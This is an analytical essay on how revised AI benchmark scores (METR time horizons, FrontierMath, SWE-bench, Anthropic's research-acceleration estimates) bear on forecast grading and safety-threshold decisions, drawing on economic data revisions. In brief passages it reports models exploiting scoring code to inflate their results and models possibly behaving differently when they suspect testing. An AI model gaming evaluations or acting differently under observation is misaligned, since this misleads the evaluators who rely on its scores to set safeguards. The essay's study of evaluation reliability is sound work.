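As she had expected, METR then changed its tasks, and it did so more than once. It also corrected its curve-fitting in March. By early December, the scores that could count as the actual result were far apart.

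| Tasks used for the actual | Longest time horizon | 24 hours looks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks on 14 January 2026 | 4 h 49 min | far too high |
| The larger set from late January | no reliable figure above 16 hours | impossible to grade |
| The set with much longer tasks, from November | about a working week | too low |

The first row is absurd as a grade, because METR stopped using those tasks two weeks after the forecast. It comes from applying the rule about the last value before a change of definition without checking when the change came. The last row follows Cotra's wording most closely, because she asked about the longest *reported* time horizon, but it relies on a secondhand account. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that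 means 40 hours, the result was close to the top of the range Cotra had considered likely, with a few weeks of the year left.

Cotra had given up on the forecast long before that. On 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, she wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If the actual figure is 40 hours, her abandoned forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her new guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. But she meant the guess to apply to software tasks like METR's older ones, whereas the November set also includes more open-ended work. She also doubted that METR could make enough long software tasks to check the guess. In August, she still considered the January figure clearly too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

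The corrected score is clearly the better one for judging another of her January forecasts. She expected the best model to reach 169 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which she thought implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, or perhaps 80% because progress slows near the top. Only about 57% of those problems were sound at the time, though nobody knew it, so a model would have had to match many wrong answers to score 80% on the original version. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June. Epoch AI kept most of the problems and was still trying to measure the same skill, so grading her on the original version would mainly test whether she had guessed how many errors it contained.

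### An AI system that saw the revised data

People have also overrated an AI system's own forecasts by ignoring revisions. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Aygün and colleagues describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which uses language models to write scientific programs, tests each program against a numerical goal, and searches for better versions. In one experiment, ERA produced a program for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 American states and territories for the current week and the next three.

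Aygün and colleagues tested ERA's program on the 2024–25 season after it had ended. They compared it with the ensemble forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines forecasts that research teams submit each week. They used the weighted interval score, which penalizes wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome, so lower is better. ERA's program averaged 25.9, 11% lower than the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

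However, hospital figures change as late reports arrive. The research teams had to use the figures available each week, while ERA's program used the figures as they stood after the season. It could therefore start from a correct count for the previous week, when the teams had only an incomplete one. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, an August 2026 note by Bracher and Funk, argues that this advantage explains virtually the whole improvement.

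They first noticed that 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of the difference between the two systems. Reporting is especially unreliable over the holidays. They then obtained the forecasts from Google's team and looked at the nine cases, out of 1,430, in which the newest available figure later changed the most. The CDC ensemble averaged 189 on these cases, and ERA's program averaged 88. That gap of about 101 per case adds up to about 909 over the nine cases, which is 20% of the total difference of roughly 4,600 over all 1,430.

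The main evidence comes from sorting all the cases by how much the newest figure later changed. A ratio of 1 means the two systems did equally well, and a lower ratio means ERA's program did better.

| Later change in the newest figure | Share of cases | ERA's score divided by the CDC ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
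| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA's program had no advantage where the figures barely changed. Sorting by the number of admissions instead of the percentage gives the same result, with a ratio of 1.01 where the newest figure changed by at most one admission. This agreement is useful because changes of less than 1% are probably most common in large states, while changes of at most one admission are probably most common in small ones.

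The evidence is strong but indirect. Weeks with large revisions may be harder to forecast for other reasons, and a better program might gain most in those weeks. Some of the 8% improvement in weeks where figures changed by only 1–5% could reflect real skill, although sorting weeks this way ignores revisions to earlier weeks, which ERA's program also had. Rerunning the program on the figures available each week would show how much of the improvement is real. Even without a rerun, the original comparison can't support the claim of an 11% improvement, because only ERA's program had the later data.

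The Google team had said in its paper that it ignored differences in what data were available at the time, but also that the improvement came from better prediction and not from "statistical artifacts". Bracher and Funk offered to link to any reply from the team, but their note doesn't link to one. They describe a later test that answers part of the criticism. In the 2025–26 season, a revised version of Google's system submitted its forecasts in real time and came first for all three diseases in the test. Bracher and Funk find this convincing, but it doesn't show that the earlier result was sound, because the team had substantially changed the method and a system's relative performance can vary a lot from season to season.

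Someone testing a method for forecasting AI progress could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a rule starts from the record time horizon on 14 January 2026 and continues the recent trend to the end of the year. With the figures available that day, the rule starts at 4 hours 49 minutes, doubles every 165 days and predicts 21 hours. With METR's figures from two weeks later, it starts at 5 hours 20 minutes, doubles every 131 days and predicts 34 hours. If the actual record at the end of the year is 40 hours, a researcher who tested the rule on the revised figures would think it had easily beaten Cotra's forecast of 24 hours, even though anyone who used the rule on 14 January would have done worse than she did.

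### Writing the rule before the forecast

Several prediction markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, have rules that try to allow for changes in METR's measurements, and the details of those rules can decide which answer wins. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) covers models released by 31 August and waits two more months for METR to measure them. The possible answers include "8 to 12 hours" and "12 to 16 hours". If Opus 4.6 had remained the best model, METR's first published estimate of about 14.5 hours would have put it in the higher range, while the corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes would have put it one minute below that range.

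Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has a separate bet for each of many thresholds and lets the organizer settle a bet as soon as a model passes its threshold. The organizer could have paid out on "more than 14 hours" in February, eleven days before METR corrected the figure. The rule also doesn't specify a set of tasks. In a rough poll posted in the comments, about a dozen METR staff put the chance that the question would have a clear answer at only around 60% on average.

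The most careful of these rules is in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which accepts a new set of tasks if it is a clear successor and its tasks are as difficult as old ones of the same length. It adjusts or excludes scores if there is evidence that contamination raised them substantially, and it makes Eli Lifland the final judge. Lifland was also the final judge for the 2025 survey, so he kept his own forecasts there anonymous. The rule doesn't specify how to show that tasks are equally difficult or how much to adjust for contamination, so much still depends on his judgement.

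Asking for a doubling time instead of a time horizon removes errors that affect every model equally, but not errors that affect some models more than others. One trader pointed out that METR's January revision had raised the figures for late 2025, so growth during 2026 would look slower than if it were measured from the original figures.

A rule can settle most of this in advance. Here is one for the longest time horizon in the first half of 2027:

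> What will be the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model released to the public between 1 January and 30 June 2027? The answer comes from METR's published figures as they stand at noon UTC on 30 September 2027, based on the tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. Later corrections don't count, and runs that exploited the scoring code count as failures. If METR has replaced those tasks, the answer is the longest time horizon on the new ones, divided by the median ratio of new to old time horizons for the five newest models that METR has measured on both. If there are fewer than five such models, the question is cancelled. If METR says only that the longest time horizon is above some limit, forecasters are graded on the probability they gave to a result above that limit. A named judge who has made no forecast on this question settles any dispute.

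Forecasts here are judged against the figure available after a limited wait, with errors corrected but the definition kept as close as possible to the one the forecasters knew. Waiting three months gives METR time to test models released in June, and would have been long enough to catch the correction to Opus 4.6's figure. The question's writers have to specify how to treat runs that exploited the scoring code, because counting them as successes more than doubled GPT-5.4's time horizon.

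The conversion between old and new tasks is the weakest part. When METR first enlarged its task set, the ratios of new to old results for five recent models ranged from 1.07 to 1.55, with a median of 1.17. Using the median would have changed Cotra's forecast from 24 hours on the old tasks to about 28 on the new ones. The ratios vary widely, so the conversion is rough, and the ratio might be quite different for tasks that take a week. Still, forecasters would know the conversion method before they chose a number, and nobody could change the method after seeing the result.

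The rule also means that some errors will surface too late to count. Epoch AI announced the extent of FrontierMath's faults about 18 months after launching the benchmark, so a three-month wait would have missed them. A two-year wait would have caught them, but a forecast about 2027 could then not be graded until 2029.

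## Safety thresholds decided on first-release evidence

A company deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards usually can't wait for corrected scores, because its staff are already using the model or preparing to release it. The organizer of a forecasting question can wait three months for corrections before settling it. The company has to act on early figures, and outsiders may later judge its decision using better ones, a problem central banks have had for decades.

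### Interest rates and revised data

In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate that a central bank should set. With everything in percent, it is:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far national output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. If the first figures show inflation of 3% and a gap of −3%, the rule gives an interest rate of 4%. If statisticians later revise these figures to 3.5% and −1%, the rule gives 5.75%. Each point of revision to inflation changes the rate by 1.5 points, and each point of revision to the gap changes it by half a point.

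In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) used the estimates and forecasts that the Federal Reserve had in each quarter to work out the policy recommendations Taylor's rule would have produced at the time. They differed considerably from those the rule produces with revised data. He also reported in an earlier version of the paper (Orphanides, 1998) that the recommendations were still changing substantially a year after the quarter in question.

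This affected how economists judged the high American inflation of the 1970s. Some had used revised data to argue that the Federal Reserve reacted too weakly to expected inflation before Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) instead used the information policymakers had at the time, from 1966 to 1995, and found that the Fed reacted strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after 1979. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) found that applying Taylor's rule to the data published during the 1970s would have led to policy much like the Fed's actual policy.

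A fair judgement of a past decision therefore has to use real-time data, but this doesn't excuse every bad outcome. Kozicki (2004), in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?*, points out that uncertain data make it harder both to set policy and to evaluate it later. If decision-makers knew at the time that first releases were often wrong by a certain amount, or usually in one direction, they could have allowed for it.

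### A trigger with a margin

Suppose a developer wants to add safeguards if a model's true level of some ability is at least T. The developer has only the first release of the model's score, x. From experience with earlier models, it believes the true level follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean x + b and standard deviation s. Here b is the average amount by which first releases fall below the true level, so it is negative if they tend to be too high.

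The developer can make two mistakes. A miss means doing nothing when the true level is at least T, and a false alarm means adding safeguards when it isn't. Let a miss cost R times as much as a false alarm, and let P be the probability that the true level is at least T. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when:

P × R > 1 − P

This is the same as P > 1/(1 + R). With the normal distribution, it holds when:

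x > T − b − s·z

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability R/(1 + R). If the two mistakes are equally bad, z is zero, and the developer acts once its best estimate reaches T. If a miss is nine times as bad, z is 1.28, and the developer should act once there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold.

Errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizons themselves, so the calculation works better in logarithms. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours, a typical revision multiplies or divides the first release by 1.5, and first releases are not biased. Then:

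ln(trigger) = ln 40 − 1.28 × ln 1.5 = 3.69 − 0.52 = 3.17

The trigger is e^3.17, or about 24 hours. The table gives the trigger for other assumptions.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Typical error: factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 3 | 35 hours | 30 hours | 25 hours |
| 9 | 32 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| 99 | 26 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |

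A developer that estimates s from past revisions will probably set it too low, because revised figures contain errors too. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a typical error of about a factor of 1.9, much larger than the March correction. With that error and a nine-to-one cost ratio, the trigger falls to 17.5 hours. METR's older tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours, so a developer relying on them would have had to act when the measurements became unreliable.

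Known bias moves the trigger in the opposite direction to b. If first releases are typically 20% too high, the 24-hour trigger rises to about 28.5 hours. If the true level is typically 20% above the first release, the trigger falls to about 20 hours. If a developer knows that contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but not which effect is larger, it should leave b at zero and increase s, which lowers the trigger.

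Even a bias in a known direction may not justify waiting if its size is uncertain. If first releases are about 20% too high but the typical error is a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.5, the trigger is 22.6 hours, slightly lower than without the bias. Models that suspect they are being tested add to the uncertainty because they may behave differently than in normal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its misalignment assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

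### OpenAI and SWE-bench

OpenAI's 2024 work on SWE-bench Verified was partly a repair to a safety test. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations of whether a model had reached the Medium risk level for autonomy. It found that faulty tasks made the benchmark systematically underestimate models' abilities. In a safety test, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating because evaluators can miss a model that has reached the risk level.

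GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened version. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a score that would have counted as Medium. If the threshold had been 30% on sound tasks, for example, the original score would have put GPT-4o well below it and the screened score above it.

A developer that had known about the bias could have set a lower trigger to allow for it. GPT-4o's score rose by 0.96 in log-odds on the screened set, and lowering the 30% trigger by the same amount gives about 14% on the original test. GPT-4o would have crossed that trigger even if the developer had not lowered it further to allow for uncertainty. The correction is rough because it comes from a single model and the screened set had a larger share of easy tasks.

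The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, affected scores even more. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. The difference is 2.7 in log-odds, almost three times the effect of moving GPT-4o to the screened tasks. A low first score may therefore reflect the developer's scaffold more than the model's ability.

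A better scaffold doesn't prove that the first measurement was wrong, since the scaffold may not have existed at the time. But a developer can foresee that people will keep improving scaffolds after a model's release. If it needs its safeguards to last a year, b should include the improvement it expects in that time. OpenAI's framework took a related approach, calling for repeated evaluations before, during and after training.

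OpenAI also warned that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the Medium level and had to be supplemented with other tests. By 2026 it was not even clear whether the benchmark's scores were too high or too low, because models could pass some of the faulty tasks from memory.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Because expected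 progress counts, the company can act before it measures a doubling.

Anthropic's public August report described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR, which had access to that version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

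In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism passes Orphanides's test, because the figure of 1.97 came from information Anthropic had in August.

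The company's "not yet" and METR's "plausible" can both be right. The estimate was just below 2 and probably too high, so the chance that the threshold had been crossed was below 50%, but it could easily have been 30%. A 30% chance would not meet a standard that requires crossing to be more likely than not, but it would meet one that requires only a 10% chance, which follows from treating a missed crossing as nine times as bad as a false alarm. As Cotra summarizes them, neither condition specifies a probability, so much of the disagreement is about how sure the company had to be.

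### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for over eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

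The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A threshold defined as a doubling of the pace therefore depends on an unproven scale, as does any other claim that progress is twice as fast.

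The factor also depends on which models are included, and it dropped to 1.4 when METR included all developers. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. A slow period before late 2025 may also have exaggerated the later increase. This is a particular problem because the threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was above its average for March 2024 to October 2025, the relevant factor is below 1.9.

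METR's overall judgement allowed for more uncertainty than the published 95% interval. METR said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion. With a central estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true factor was at least 2 is about 37% using the published interval, or about 44% if 1.3 to 3 is treated as an 80% interval. The extra uncertainty changes this chance little because the central estimate is so close to the threshold. On either figure, the company should act if it considers a miss at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If it considers a miss nine times as bad, it should act once the measured factor reaches about 1.6, using the narrower interval.

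These probabilities leave out the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted most of it. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and indicate where a redaction mattered. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

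Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, collects some of the figures that the public saw between August and November. Together with the August figures, they make up a short history of the estimate:

| When in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public report | less than 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private report | just below 2 |
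| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | System card for a Claude Haiku model | about 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 |

Much of the apparent steady upward revision in the last three rows came from adding models. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. The private figure in August, which may rest on different indicators, was already higher than the later public ones.

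In economics, everyone can usually look up the same version of the data on the same day. Here Anthropic, METR and the public each had different data at the time. An outsider who saw only "at least 1.5" in September had less reason to call for safeguards than Anthropic did. Each party's decision therefore has to be judged on the figures it had then, which in Anthropic's case included private ones.

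### Met on expectation

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since the system card covers a single model while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

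Acting on an expectation is sensible when the quantity is rising quickly. It amounts to a positive b, because the company compares the threshold with the level it expects soon instead of the level it last measured. But an expectation is much harder to check than a score. If Anthropic's forecast turns out to be wrong, nobody can tell from the later figures alone whether it was unreasonable in November or just unlucky.

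The condition about causes is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, but stressed that this number was uncertain. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company will buy more computing power for experiments so that their extra ideas don't have to wait. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to:

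labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labor and computing power grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the growth, measured in logarithms. That share of METR's 80% is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* computing power as the explanation, but his argument concerns the computing power used for experiments.

Still, the argument doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to say it had met the threshold. If the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it more useful, AI still caused the purchase. The policy contrasts automation with growth in computing power and doesn't cover a case where automation leads to that growth. The policy also requires only that the acceleration be *plausibly* due to AI. Cotra, who wasn't part of METR's project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November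 that the threshold had already been crossed.

### Acting early, waiting for an audit, or judging more widely

Developers could set an early trigger with a margin, as in the 24-hour example. The main objection is that most alarms close to the trigger will be false. When the first-release figure is exactly 24 hours, the chance that the true level is 40 hours or more is only 10%. Safeguards cost money, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously if they are usually wrong.

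This objection is weaker when abilities are growing fast, because a false alarm then usually means acting too soon rather than unnecessarily. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, the best time horizon grows from 24 to 40 hours in about 82 days. A false alarm would then burden the developer with safeguards less than three months before it needed them. The burden would be much greater if progress stopped at 30 hours.

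A developer also has a reason to choose too small a margin, because it bears the burden of every false alarm while other people bear much of the harm from a miss. The formula can't correct for this, since the developer supplies the cost ratio. But if the developer has to publish R, s and b before testing a model, outsiders can at least challenge the values, and the developer can't choose them to suit the result.

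Waiting for audited evidence would avoid decisions based on mistakes such as METR's curve-fitting error, but audits take time. METR began its work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, 85 days later. At the same doubling time, a time horizon of 24 hours at the start of such an audit would grow to 41 hours by the end, crossing a 40-hour threshold before the audit was finished.

An audit can be worth the wait if it is quick and removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose it reduces the typical error from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2, and so raises the trigger from 24 to 32 hours. The time horizon takes about 45 days to grow that much, so a longer audit will probably finish after the developer should have acted. METR had unusual access, but its assessment still left a range from 1.3 to 3.

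Audits also depend on the company's cooperation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic and didn't test the unreleased models itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August.

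A developer can add safeguards at the early trigger and remove them if an audit finds that the model is well below the threshold. This works for access restrictions and extra monitoring, which are easy to reverse. The case for waiting for the audit is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be undone.

Some companies rely less on benchmark triggers and more on a wider judgement of the evidence. Anthropic had good reason to do so because its clearest evaluations had saturated. Staff estimates can also be informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that they worked about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model as without it. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast.

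Cotra starts from the fact that a model's ability depends on both better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labor would have to be around 10 times today. The agreement with the poll is encouraging, but her estimate could be far off, and people often misjudge how much faster they work.

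The main objection to wider judgement is that outsiders can't check it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and thought it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

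A benchmark trigger is cruder, but it is harder to reinterpret after the result is known. The company can still change the trigger, however. Anthropic's August report announced new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in the report that its models might give such people significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

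The new wording may describe the danger better. But a model that may have crossed the old threshold is now below the new one, even though its abilities and scores have not changed. Checking whether a company kept its commitments therefore requires both the scores and the threshold in force on the day of the decision.

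## Should benchmark scores be kept like economic statistics?

Few benchmark maintainers keep their scores in a form that makes it easy to check an old decision. They could copy the economists and keep every published score with its date, its test version and the results behind it. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Revisions to benchmark scores are common and large.
2. Revisions change the conclusions people draw.
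3. A dated record lets anyone separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later.
4. The record is cheap.

Large revisions are common among closely audited benchmarks. GPT-5.5's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, doubled after the corrections. But people tend to audit the benchmarks they already distrust. Most of the scores compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index moved by less than a point in about eight months. Nobody knows how large a typical revision is, because hardly anyone has kept the old scores needed to calculate it.

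Revisions have also changed conclusions. The faults in FrontierMath made a fifth of its problems look too hard for 2025 models, and the grade for AI 2027's programming forecast depends on which score is used. Companies also rely on the scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

The third premise holds for public figures. Bracher and Funk could challenge Google's hospital forecasts only because someone had kept the earlier versions of the admissions data. But a public record can't show what a company knew privately, such as Anthropic's unpublished August estimate of its own speed-up.

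*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces the responses and marks, which evaluators usually discard after adding up the score. Releasing them takes some converting, checking and uploading, but no new runs. Rebuilding a lost record takes much more work, as Croushore and Stark found when they spent eight years on old economic publications. Occasionally an outsider keeps a copy by luck, as with the data file behind Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which has an update stamp of 11 June 2026, the day before Epoch AI released version 2.

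A dated record preserves corrections, but somebody still has to pay for the audits that lead to them, and those audits are not cheap. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

If the premises are right, maintainers should keep dated records of benchmark scores. It doesn't follow that the newest score is always the best, or that AI needs a statistical agency. Most of the objections below are much stronger against those two claims than against keeping records.

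### Where the comparison with economics is weak

Unlike GDP, a benchmark score measures a product whose developer is trying to raise that score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) draws on about 100 studies and lists misaligned incentives and gaming among the field's systemic flaws. Later data, such as insurance records, usually bring an economic figure closer to the truth, but a contaminated benchmark score may stay too high forever, and the scores of later models may be even more inflated.

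On a public benchmark, the oldest models may have the cleanest scores, because they are more likely to have finished training before the test items leaked. This is a good reason not to trust the newest scores automatically, and it makes the dates more useful. If test items leaked in May, a reader needs to know whether a model's training ended before or after that.

Developers also withdraw old models, so nobody can test them again, just as economists can't rerun a past quarter. If the models' responses were stored, researchers can still rescore them after correcting an answer key or a scoring program. Researchers need to link the old and new series, using models tested on both versions, only when the benchmark has new tasks.

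Even when a model is still available, rerunning a benchmark may not reproduce the original score. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench's software environments can vary with the build date, because the build downloads packages from outside sources, often without specifying a version. Maintainers therefore need to store the finished environment as well as the build instructions.

Benchmarks also change what they measure more often than GDP does, and maintainers can't always restate the old scores. With version numbers, readers can at least see which scores they can compare. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its runs of SWE-bench Verified. It called the result version 2.0.0 and reran key models, which did significantly better. A software update the next day, which it didn't expect to affect scores, became version 2.0.1. But if a benchmark gets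 a major new version every year, no single version has a trend longer than a year.

No organization has a duty to correct benchmark scores, and some that correct them anyway rely on AI developers for money or access. Official statistical agencies have problems too. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports deep cuts at the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and experts there expect the lost expertise to take time to replace.

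In AI, outsiders can do part of a statistical agency's work if they have the data. OpenAI audited Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, and ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's human times. But volunteers choose what to audit and when to stop. An agency would have to revise on schedule, even when the result was dull or embarrassing, and a good record doesn't oblige anyone to do this.

### Public trust and the 2025 job figures

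Frequent revisions may also make people distrust the figures. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. The bureau also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Trump accused the bureau of manipulating the figures for political reasons (Rugaber, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*, 2025). *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (Axios, 2025) notes that agencies like the bureau had historically been insulated from politics.

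*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the posts in which Trump made the accusation. He cited earlier overstatements of 818,000 and 112,000 jobs as evidence that McEntarfer had faked the figures to help his opponent in the 2024 election. The bureau had published both corrections before election day, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to help her. Bloom and colleagues say that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

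They also estimated the cost of the lost trust. They used an index of economic policy uncertainty, calculated from newspaper articles, and compared its average in the week before the firing with its average in the week beginning that day. The increase implied a loss of roughly $20 billion in output. From this they estimated that preserving trust is worth about $25 for every $1 of the bureau's $704 million budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and the weak jobs report may have prompted some of the articles. The estimate also measures the damage from firing the commissioner, so it doesn't show that routine revisions reduce trust.

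Still, people making the accusation could cite the revisions. The Daily Economy's *Economic Data Revisions Show the Limits of Real-Time Measurement, Not Malfeasance* argues, much as Croushore does, that figures published in time to be useful have to be revised later. An agency that left its errors uncorrected could hide them only until somebody else found them.

Benchmark maintainers are in some ways more open to suspicion than the bureau, because they can choose when to revise and may have taken money from a company whose models they test. Correcting FrontierMath greatly raised the score of GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI has a good answer to any suspicion of favoritism, since other companies' scores rose too and an Anthropic model came first. A fixed timetable for revisions would make it harder to claim that a maintainer had revised the scores because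 it disliked the latest result. Small corrections could wait for the next scheduled version, but serious faults need an immediate notice, like the one Epoch AI posted a month before it released the corrected scores.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Some researchers doubt that the scores themselves are worth much. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual criticisms and asks why benchmarks still led to so much progress.

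Hardt argues that benchmarks ranked models reliably. Models that did better on ImageNet, the central image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other image datasets too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures, however, did not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

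If he is right, a revision that leaves the ranking unchanged, as FrontierMath's correction roughly did, hardly matters to a researcher choosing between two methods. But a forecaster who predicted a score of 85%, or a developer who promised safeguards once a model reached some level of ability, needs the actual scores and not just a ranking, even though the scores are flawed.

Hardt is also less confident about rankings of today's language models. Developers train them on different, mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model can rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. *Position* (2025), which summarizes his evidence, says rankings are stable only when all the models have had the same training data. Hardt suggests training every model a little further on the same task-specific data before testing it. Outsiders can rarely do this freely with the leading models, and the scores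 would describe the adapted models, not the ones people use.

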